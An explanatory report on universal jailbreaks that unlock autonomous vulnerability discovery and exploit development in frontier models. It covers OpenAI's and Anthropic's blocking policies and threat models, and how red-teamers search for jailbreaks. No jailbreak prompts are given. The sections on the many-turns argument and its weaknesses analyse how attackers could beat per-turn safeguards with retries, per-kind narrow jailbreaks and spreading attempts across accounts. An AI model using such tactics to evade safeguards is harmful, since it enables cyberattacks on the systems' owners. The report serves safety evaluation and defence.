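# Universal jailbreaks that unlock autonomous vulnerability discovery and exploit development in frontier AI models

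## What a universal jailbreak is and what it can unlock

A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that defeats its safeguards across many different prohibited requests, without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that testers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of their work on the GPT-5.6 models up to launch. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks in vulnerability discovery (searching software for security flaws) and exploit development (writing code that uses those flaws). OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

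UK AISI, a British government body, has tested frontier AI systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, alongside two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. GPT-6 Astra followed it on 3 September.

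### Flaws, exploits and safeguards

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An attacker with a zero-day exploit can get into systems whose owners have installed every available update.

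Skill at this work is dual use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. In a two-week exercise, UK AISI staff used a range of frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. An intruder could run the same search to find problems to exploit. Removing the skill from a model would take it away from defenders as well as attackers, so developers mostly keep it and try to control its use.

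Safeguards are the controls that limit misuse of a deployed model. They include training the model to refuse, automated classifiers that detect prohibited prompts or responses, action against abusive accounts, and rules on who can access what. A narrow jailbreak bypasses these safeguards for one behaviour or a few, while a universal jailbreak works from one prohibited request to the next. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that the jailbreak UK AISI's testers found in GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, produced prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied.

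### From forbidden text to finished work

A jailbroken chatbot produces only text, such as a description of a flaw or a draft of an exploit. The user then has to judge whether it is correct, set up a copy of the target, run the code and, if it fails, work out why and ask again. These steps take skill, and a person without it gets stuck at the first wrong answer.

An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. In a tool call, the model sends the software around it a request to run a command, open a file or search the web, and receives the output. A jailbroken agent can therefore do the testing and fixing that a text answer leaves to the reader. It runs its draft, reads the error, revises the draft and runs it again, for dozens or hundreds of steps.

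A modest gain in self-correction can turn an agent that rarely finishes a task into one that usually does. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a failure at any of them ends it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its attempts. If it can detect a failure and retry the step once at the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the model finishes about 92% of its attempts. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and real failures are not independent.

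OpenAI's internal test VulnLMP has a model look for vulnerabilities in real, widely used software, using a research setup that can pursue many lines of investigation at once. Sol ran campaigns lasting several days, with supervision redirecting them over time. It produced inputs that triggered faults, reproduced the resulting crashes and analysed their causes, but did not produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI said the bottleneck was now judgement, especially in deciding which leads deserved deep investment, rather than breadth of search.

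Long tasks are also harder to jailbreak, because safeguards can intervene at every step an agent takes, whereas they may have only one chance to stop a chatbot's harmful answer. The steps involve different kinds of requests, such as reading code, testing a crash and building an exploit, so a narrow jailbreak would probably fail at one of them. OpenAI treats jailbreaks that keep working throughout such long tasks as the highest priority to block.

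### High and Critical

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. A model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems with added protections against attack), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

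The Critical level also has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had become OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, explains that this means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

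The most telling evidence for that rating comes from tests supervised by OpenAI's own security experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, but did not share their own expertise. They could step in only for safety and to check results. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents at a time. Against a hardened browser, it found several unknown vulnerabilities and had a working chain of exploits after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the chain to the release version, which took another 12 hours. Against the core of a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that raises a user's privileges on the machine.

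These are strong results, but outsiders cannot check them because OpenAI is withholding the product names and the mechanics while the flaws may remain unpatched. The first Critical condition also refers to many hardened systems, whereas OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating-system kernel in detail. The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The findings may differ because OpenAI and Irregular define "hardened" differently. When deciding how strong the safeguards must be, it is safer to rate a borderline model too high than too low.

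### What the test scores measure

Automated tests allow a closer comparison of the two models, as long as one considers what each test measures. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. It earns credit for partial progress, from reaching the flawed code to making the engine run code of the attacker's choosing.

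ExploitGym is stricter. Each of its 869 challenges gives the model an input that already triggers a flaw, and the model scores only if it develops that input into an exploit that runs code on a remote target. Of these challenges, 502 come from ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 from V8 and 186 from the Linux kernel.

Both tests measure how well a model develops exploits for flaws that someone else has found. SEC-Bench Pro covers more of the discovery process. The model must locate 183 vulnerabilities in two browser engines with only broad hints, and produce a file that proves each one.

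| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits from known browser-engine flaws, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Run code through 20 recent browser-engine flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Build complete exploits from known flaws, no partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find and reproduce flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
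| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The first four rows come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The perfect score in the top row is the least trustworthy, because Astra may have seen the old vulnerabilities in its training data. OpenAI thinks this may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead.

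OpenAI responded by building a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39%, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. A perfect score may be impossible because some of the vulnerabilities may not let an attacker run code. Sol's score of 5.5% is also too low because the test stops a model after 300 turns. With looser limits, Sol reached 11.5%, which reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to more than threefold. That is still a large gap for two models released less than two months apart.

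FrontierCyber, the last row, is Irregular's own test and the closest of the five to a real attacker's problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that the targets are off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prepared route to an exploit. In the September results, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 38% of the challenges and Sol solved 15%. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest class, which Irregular calls Elite. In July, Irregular had reported that Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges, about 10%, so scores are safer to compare within one round of testing than between rounds.

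### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Most of these tests pose one problem at a time, but an attack on an organisation involves solving many in sequence, across many machines. UK AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure whether a model can sustain such an attack. The best known is The Last Ones, which UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

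No model had completed the range before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model at the time. GPT-5.5 later finished 2 of 10 attempts, and Sol finished 7 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to give precise rates, but the upward trend is hard to dispute. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and expects that it would do better with a higher limit.

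Models have progressed more slowly on other ranges. On Doing Life, a range with anti-virus software on every machine, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished. Mythos Preview at first failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

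The test ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no active defenders who watch the network and respond, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. On a monitored network, one alarm at step 5 could end the attack. The simulated networks are also smaller and simpler than real ones. UK AISI therefore concludes only that Sol, once someone has given it network access and told it to attack, can attack at least small business networks with weak security, a description that fits many real organisations.

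### Scores with the safeguards off

Testers often switch off safeguards before measuring what a model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task. OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the safeguards used in its public products. Mobile Europe reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* that UK AISI gives models internet access and disables some safety filters in its tests. The scores indicate the level of capability that a complete bypass of the safeguards could unlock, which an ordinary subscriber cannot reach just by asking.

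Someone with an actual jailbreak might get less capability than the scores suggest, because the jailbreak may leave some safeguards in place or its contorted prompts may make the model worse at the task. The scores can also be too low. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on capability because longer runs, better prompts or further training could bring out more than its testers saw.

At launch, the public version of Astra would do much less than the version that was tested. It would review code for security problems and help patch them, but it refused to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a small demonstration that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen that restriction for defenders through a separate access programme called Daybreak. For everyone else, the safeguards are what stop the public version from doing what the tested model did when it broke into a hardened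 browser in under two days.

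## Deciding which cyber uses to block, and why universal jailbreaks come first

A developer that wants its model to help defenders more than attackers has to decide which requests to block. It usually starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, what they would try to do, and which parts of the attack they could not manage alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the method in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The developer picks the worst plausible outcomes, guided by past disasters such as the Morris worm and the NotPetya attack. It breaks each attack into the steps an attacker must complete, a sequence known as a kill chain. Then it looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers, and tries to keep the model from helping attackers past them.

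### The attacks OpenAI plans for

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 gives priority to three kinds of attack that it counts as catastrophic:

- an intrusion into industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as power plants;
- a wormable flaw in a widely deployed system, meaning one that lets malicious code spread from machine to machine by itself;
- an intrusion into international banking systems on a scale of billions of dollars.

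OpenAI has in mind mid-tier nation states, cyber-terrorist groups and criminal operations. It thinks limited skill, capacity, hardware and budget currently hold these groups back, since they have to complete the operation while evading the target's defences. In its February 2026 threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex, on which the later one largely rests, OpenAI described such attacks as sustained campaigns in which attackers combine several capabilities over time, often with custom tools, and adapt as they go.

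OpenAI designs its safeguards against mass attacks on weakly defended systems as well as against the three catastrophic scenarios. It describes the recent gains in its models as broad but shallow: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 can pursue vulnerability research and exploit development over long stretches, potentially at scale, against targets without strong protections. These gains don't necessarily remove the bottlenecks in the catastrophic scenarios, but they could be enough for a moderately skilled person with little money who attacks many weak targets and doesn't need to breach any particular one. An attack that works on only 1% of 100,000 machines still compromises 1,000 of them.

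Companies disagree about which attackers' gains in capability should count. Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, is a model that could help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta's first threshold is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, whoever the attacker is. Most companies concentrate on low-skilled attackers and say little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum accepts that these groups may be the most capable of causing great harm. The Forum also leaves open how to weigh a small gain for thousands of novices against a large gain for one capable group.

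For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept the three scenarios but could no longer assume that hardened targets were mostly out of reach. It now assesses risk across a whole operation or campaign, because a user can assemble a harmful workflow from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, build reliable exploits, link the steps and keep an intrusion going. It asks this about well-resourced attackers as well as small groups.

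### OpenAI's line: scale and autonomy

OpenAI's limits on cyber uses of GPT-5.6 depend largely on how much of the work the model does without a person. Users may ask it to teach cybersecurity, debug code, automate a company's security operations or help with a search for vulnerabilities that a human leads. OpenAI prohibits plainly malicious work, such as developing advanced malware and releasing it indiscriminately.

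Some dual-use work falls between these categories, and OpenAI considers it too dangerous to offer everyone. One example is long-horizon agentic vulnerability research, in which the model itself leads a long search for flaws. Another is chained exploitation of live systems that belong to someone else, which uses several flaws in sequence because a single flaw rarely gives an attacker full control of a well-protected system. OpenAI's automated monitors apply a similar restriction, blocking responses that involve "scaled agentic vulnerability research and chained exploit development" for anyone outside its programme for verified users. OpenAI repeated that wording for Astra.

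The reason for this line is that, in July, OpenAI judged its models better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. Broad access would therefore help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI warned that this advantage might narrow as offensive capabilities improved, and less than two months later it rated Astra Critical.

The default settings are much stricter than the written examples suggest. When OpenAI tested the models without the looser settings for verified defenders, Sol completed only 5% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, and Astra completed 2.4%. Such an exploit isn't necessarily part of a chain or a large-scale search, so anyone judging a reported jailbreak has to determine whether it unlocked the work OpenAI most wants to prevent or something OpenAI blocks only as a precaution.

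### Anthropic's four classes

Anthropic sorts requests mainly by the kind of activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5 with fewer. After a dispute over a reported jailbreak took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block.

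| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of physical equipment, evading security software, taking stolen data off a victim's devices | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges on a machine, high-uplift vulnerability finding | Block until better controls can limit access to legitimate users |
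| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with occasional mistaken blocks |

Anthropic judges that the activities it prohibits are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The distinction isn't always clear. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software, but Anthropic prohibits it because the potential harm is high and real attackers often do it.

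High-risk dual use is harder to judge from the request alone. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester and the criminal may ask the model for exactly the same thing, and a classifier that reads the conversation can't verify that the tester has permission, so Anthropic blocks both. As a result, Fable 5 blocks legitimate professional work, in addition to harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake.

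Anthropic's policy puts much less weight on the number of steps than OpenAI's does. Anthropic classes developing a single exploit as high-risk, whether a person or an agent leads the work. OpenAI's written policy gives human researchers more freedom, but a rule about scale is harder to enforce one request at a time, since an attacker can split a large project into small, ordinary-looking pieces. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply to a single request, but it hinders legitimate users more.

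The two companies still guard much the same targets. Anthropic classes security tests of industrial control systems and financial infrastructure, including interbank messaging, as high-risk. It prohibits worms and the sabotage of power or water systems altogether. These rules cover most of OpenAI's three catastrophic scenarios.

### Why the boundary on vulnerability finding moves

Uplift is the extra capability that someone gains from using the model. High-uplift vulnerability finding means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Searching code for flaws is therefore low-risk if other models or tools could find them too, and high-risk if only Fable 5 could.

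Anthropic doesn't want to block all vulnerability finding, because defenders depend on it. If many models can find a flaw, an attacker gains little by using Fable 5 to find it, while a defender who finds it can fix it. But a jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere if only Fable 5 can find the flaw. Anthropic is stricter about exploits and blocks their automatic generation, because attackers can sometimes build one from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixed the flaw.

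The boundary between uses to block and uses to allow moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, an attacker would have gained a lot. The same model behavior would give an attacker nothing today, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

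As a result, Anthropic doesn't fully control where it draws the line. If another developer releases an equally capable model, a type of flaw that Fable 5 was meant to withhold can immediately become low-risk. The reasoning could also become circular. Suppose two companies each have a model that can find a flaw no other model can. Each could cite the other's model as a widely available alternative and stop blocking the search. To avoid this, a company would have to compare its model with what others provide while their safeguards are working. Anthropic's definition leaves open whether the comparison should be made this way.

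The rule is also hard to apply in advance. A request to check a program for flaws may read the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw only a top specialist would notice, and often no one knows which until the search is over. A classifier therefore has to estimate what the answer might contain, which helps explain why Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests to let fewer high-risk ones through.

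OpenAI has a different reason for changing which cyber uses it blocks. Its decision depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from broad access, which can change with each new model.

### The argument from many turns

Once a developer has decided which cyber uses to block, it must decide which jailbreaks to fix first. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and is less concerned about those that work on a single task, because "meaningful uplift in Cyber is agentic" and requires dozens to hundreds of turns, in each of which the model acts and receives a result. If each turn needed a separate jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the model's performance would degrade and the attacker's cost would rise exponentially.

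Testers allow for tasks of that length. OpenAI reports that Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns on each challenge, and The Next Web compares ExploitBench results at 600 turns and at the usual 300. These upper limits don't show how many turns a typical success takes, but they suggest that a limit of a few dozen would cut some attempts short.

The risk of being blocked by the safeguards compounds with each step in the same way as the risk of an agent's own mistakes. If every turn independently has the same chance *p* of getting through, the chance that all *n* turns get through is *pⁿ*. The following figures are illustrations, not measurements of any real safeguard.

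| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 30 turns | 100 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% at each turn, no retries | 21% | 0.6% | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% at each turn, no retries | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 95% at each turn, one independent retry per turn | 93% | 78% | 47% |
| 95% once, for the whole task | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The first row shows why OpenAI can tolerate a safeguard that misses most individual requests. A jailbreak that gets past it 95% of the time looks like a complete success in a chat, but it almost never gets through 100 turns, because each turn is a fresh chance of being stopped.

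A universal jailbreak violates the assumption that the turns are independent, because a technique that works on one turn will probably work on later turns too. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, the attacker has to succeed only once, however long the task is. Real universal jailbreaks fall between the first row and the last, because a technique that works on most requests can still fail on some.

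Anthropic ranks jailbreaks similarly. It considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do, and it calls universal jailbreaks the most concerning category. It adds that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

Putting universal jailbreaks first is also practical. Anthropic says that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that extract some cyber information in specific circumstances. A developer that waited to eliminate all of these before releasing a model might never release one. A more realistic goal is to ensure that the jailbreaks people find are narrow.

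### Where the argument weakens

Retries are the most obvious problem. In the 95% case, a single retry at each turn raises the chance of completing 100 turns from 0.6% to 78%. Retries also undermine the claim that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the length of the task. That claim holds if one block sends the attacker back to the beginning, in which case completing 100 turns in a row takes about 169 attempts from the start on average. If the attacker can repeat just the blocked turn, the task takes about 105 turns including retries, only five more than the minimum, and the effort grows in proportion to the length.

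The retry figures probably overstate the attacker's chances, though, because they assume each retry has an independent 95% chance of getting through. A classifier that blocks a request is likely to block a close copy of it. Suppose 95 of the 100 turns are harmless enough to get through every time, while the classifier reliably catches the other five. The average pass rate is still 95%, but the attacker can't complete the task with simple retries and has to find another way to make those five requests.

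Retries also leave evidence. An attacker who repeats each blocked turn in the 95% case will trigger about five blocks over 100 turns. OpenAI may review or restrict an account that repeatedly attempts exploit chaining or scaled vulnerability research. Anthropic gives a technique a lower score for ease of use in an attack if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on the developer connecting the failed attempts, which is harder if the attacker spreads them over several accounts.

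Another weakness in OpenAI's argument is that an attacker may not need a new jailbreak for every turn, because many turns in a long task resemble each other. An agent may make 80 requests to read code and 20 to test a crash, and a narrow jailbreak that works for one request could work for every request of that kind. The attacker would then need one jailbreak for each kind of request that the safeguards block, and there may be far fewer kinds than turns. The variety of restricted work in a task would therefore matter more than the task's length. With five blocked kinds, and a 95% chance of finding a lasting jailbreak for each, the attacker would have all five 77% of the time.

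Experts pose a different problem because they may need the model for only part of the task. Someone who can already plan an attack, find a way into the network and write most of the exploit may be stuck on a single step. A narrow jailbreak that gets them past that step could help them more than an agent that does the easy parts.

Early evidence suggests that models were most useful to skilled people for narrow subtasks. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex helped highly skilled practitioners with such subtasks, especially in vulnerability research and exploitation, but did worse when a task required prolonged coordination. It averaged a 72% success rate on Irregular's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, but solved nothing on a separate test of multi-stage operations. Later models sustain long tasks much better, as Sol's results on the simulated corporate network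 show. That makes a universal jailbreak more valuable to an attacker, but an expert can still use a narrow one.

This objection also has limits, because a single hard step for an expert can be a long job for the model. Irregular's limit of 1,000 turns applied to individual challenges, and finding one flaw in a browser may involve reading thousands of lines of code and testing many false leads. If the safeguards block several of these activities, the expert again needs a fairly broad jailbreak. A short question with a valuable answer is harder to defend against, because the attacker needs to get past the safeguards only once.

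Both companies allow for such cases. For Astra, OpenAI prioritizes broadly reusable attacks but also tracks task-specific failures that "enable a consequential step in a severe-harm pathway". That is more cautious than its position in July, when it said only that single-task jailbreaks concerned it less. Anthropic allows assessors to raise a jailbreak's severity because of one sufficiently dangerous output, such as a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

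OpenAI's list of catastrophes shows why the exception is necessary. An intrusion into a bank or a power plant requires a long series of different actions, so prioritizing universal jailbreaks makes sense there. A mass attack on weakly defended systems also benefits from a technique that works repeatedly. But an attack through a wormable flaw can spread by itself once someone has built the exploit. If a capable group lacks only the flaw, a narrow jailbreak that supplies it could do more damage than a universal one used by a novice.

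## Searching for universal jailbreaks, and what testers have found

Developers can't tell from a model's design whether a universal jailbreak for it exists, so they ask people to look for one. In this work, called red-teaming, authorised testers try to defeat the safeguards so that the developer can repair them. In 2026, UK AISI's testers often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models, while Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing had found none in Claude Fable 5. Comparing these figures requires knowing who searched, what they could see and what they counted as success.

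### Who searches

A developer's own red-teamers usually have the most inside information. In much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra, staff used the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the internal policies behind the safeguards. OpenAI says this helped them understand why an attack had succeeded or failed and adapt the next one.

Government institutes test models from outside the companies that develop them. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about UK AISI's findings, Xander Davies said his team had spent two years working on universal jailbreaks with most frontier developers.

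Developers also bring in private firms. OpenAI used four for GPT-5.6 and four for Astra, without naming them. It values testers who have worked on several of its launches, because they already know its policies and can build on their earlier attacks. But returning testers may carry the same blind spots from one launch to the next.

Bounty programmes open the search to more people. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 covered biology, not cybersecurity, but its rules show how precisely a developer can define a successful jailbreak. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that, from an empty chat, got past the safeguards on all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. Applicants needed experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July and was limited to the desktop version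 of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Anthropic set up a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security problems to companies. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

Some findings reach the developer indirectly. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had provided only verbal evidence, although Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. A developer needs more than a verbal account to reproduce a jailbreak. OpenAI asks Astra's testers to submit a full record of what the tester and the model did during an attack.

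### How OpenAI organised the search on GPT-5.6

The four private firms received access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026 and tested it for more than a month. Each firm had a special connection to the model that behaved like the public product but also showed in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Testers could also read the reasoning of the safety monitor, the model that decides whether a response breaks OpenAI's rules. UK AISI had the same information, plus the exact wording of the policy.

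This is grey-box access. It falls between black-box testing, where testers see only what a customer sees, and white-box testing, where they can inspect everything.

The private firms concentrated on finding universal jailbreaks. An attack qualified if it drew prohibited output on several test requests. OpenAI graded the responses against set criteria for cybersecurity and biology, then tried the qualifying attacks on longer tests that require many steps. It adjusted its policies and safeguards as findings came in. UK AISI similarly reported jailbreaks and tested again after OpenAI had improved the system.

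Testers disagree on how much an attack must unlock to count as universal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The main prize in OpenAI's biology bounty required success on all five questions. An attack that worked on four of them would have met FAR.AI's threshold but could have earned only a smaller award from OpenAI.

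UK AISI's definition focuses more on what the user can accomplish. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. An attack that unlocks a wide range of short answers but fails during a long task would not meet that definition, though it might pass a test based on separate questions.

### Expert and automated search

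In an expert search, a person tries an attack, studies the response and decides what to try next. In an automated search, software generates and scores the attempts. Many campaigns use both, as did the private firms that tested GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's own automated search on GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. A single Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, would need about 80 years to do that much computing, and a cluster of 1,000 would need about a month.

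OpenAI divides its methods into three broad classes. Optimisation-based search repeatedly changes an attack and keeps the changes that improve its score. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. Test-time search lets the attacker use more computation on each problem while the test is running. The searches found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI used the best of them to strengthen its safeguards.

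UK AISI still found others, often within hours, probably because an automated search mainly explores the kinds of attack its designers prepared it to generate. More computing power helps it cover those kinds more thoroughly, but a skilled person may try a different kind. The 700,000 hours of search may still have slowed UK AISI down, but OpenAI has published no comparison that would settle this.

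Automated methods are improving too. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, the cost of an attack may depend less on a few specialists' time and more on the price of computing.

GPU hours are also hard to compare between models. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU hours for one measured part of its automated search on Astra, far fewer than the figure for GPT-5.6. The Astra figure counts only Astra's own computation and leaves out the models that attacked it or helped the attackers. OpenAI also had more efficient attackers by then, including an automated red-teaming agent called GPT-Red. The total effort on Astra could therefore have been smaller or larger than the effort on GPT-5.6.

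### What inside information does to a test

Grey-box access speeds up a search because the tester learns more from each failure. Suppose a system has three separate checks, each applied to a different part of an attack, and only one of 20 variations of each part gets through. A tester who can see which check blocked an attempt can solve them one at a time, in at most 60 attempts, while a tester who learns only that the attempt failed may have to try up to 8,000 combinations. Real checks overlap, and testers without grey-box access still pick up some clues, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice, but it could still be large.

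A grey-box tester therefore probably needs less time than an equally skilled outsider. OpenAI stresses that real attackers can't see the classifier labels its testers saw. It doesn't estimate how much longer an attacker would take without them, so nobody can convert UK AISI's "hours" into a figure for an ordinary user.

Account controls are another reason the test can be easier than a real attack. An outsider who sends blocked requests for hours risks losing the account, and would have to slow down or start again with a new one. A tester with a special connection may never face that problem.

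Other differences favour the attacker. A testing campaign before launch involves a limited number of people for a few weeks, but after launch anyone can study the safeguards for as long as the model is available and share what they learn. Some inside information also becomes public. For example, Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block gives outsiders some of the kind of information that UK AISI got from OpenAI's policy wording.

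The main benefit of grey-box access is better coverage. OpenAI says it let testers probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than they could have through the ordinary product. This helps when the goal is to find and repair as many flaws as possible before launch, because testers don't waste time guessing which check stopped them. A campaign meant to estimate how long an attacker would take should instead have testers use the public product with ordinary accounts. One campaign can't do both well, and most published results come from campaigns designed for repair.

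### From minutes to hours

UK AISI has the longest run of measurements. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The red-teamers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

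In his talk the same month, Davies said the time needed to break some models' safeguards had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, about a fortyfold increase. He also said that breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

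Davies found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. He attributed the improvement in resistance to developers' engineering work on safeguards, so a developer can't expect its next model to be harder to jailbreak simply because it is more capable.

GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query, including in settings where the model acted as an agent over many turns, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final setup because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration problem.

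External red-teamers ran separate campaigns on GPT-5.5, using requests OpenAI had chosen to test the limits of its policy on the most serious cyber misuse. They also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI says the final configuration blocked all the high-severity ones it had verified. Those were attacks OpenAI already knew about. UK AISI would have had to try new ones to find out whether the repaired system was harder to break.

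UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 repeatedly and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often taking only hours to develop them. The jailbreaks did not appear to make the model worse at public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI used the results of each round to improve the system, but UK AISI found more jailbreaks in the next.

The testers' success in round after round is more informative than the time any one jailbreak took. A single jailbreak might have exploited an isolated mistake that OpenAI could fix, but repeated success suggests that many usable attacks exist and that fixing a few leaves others.

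### No universal jailbreak reported for Fable 5

Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios on 9 June, the day Fable 5 was released, that the company had tested the model through internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

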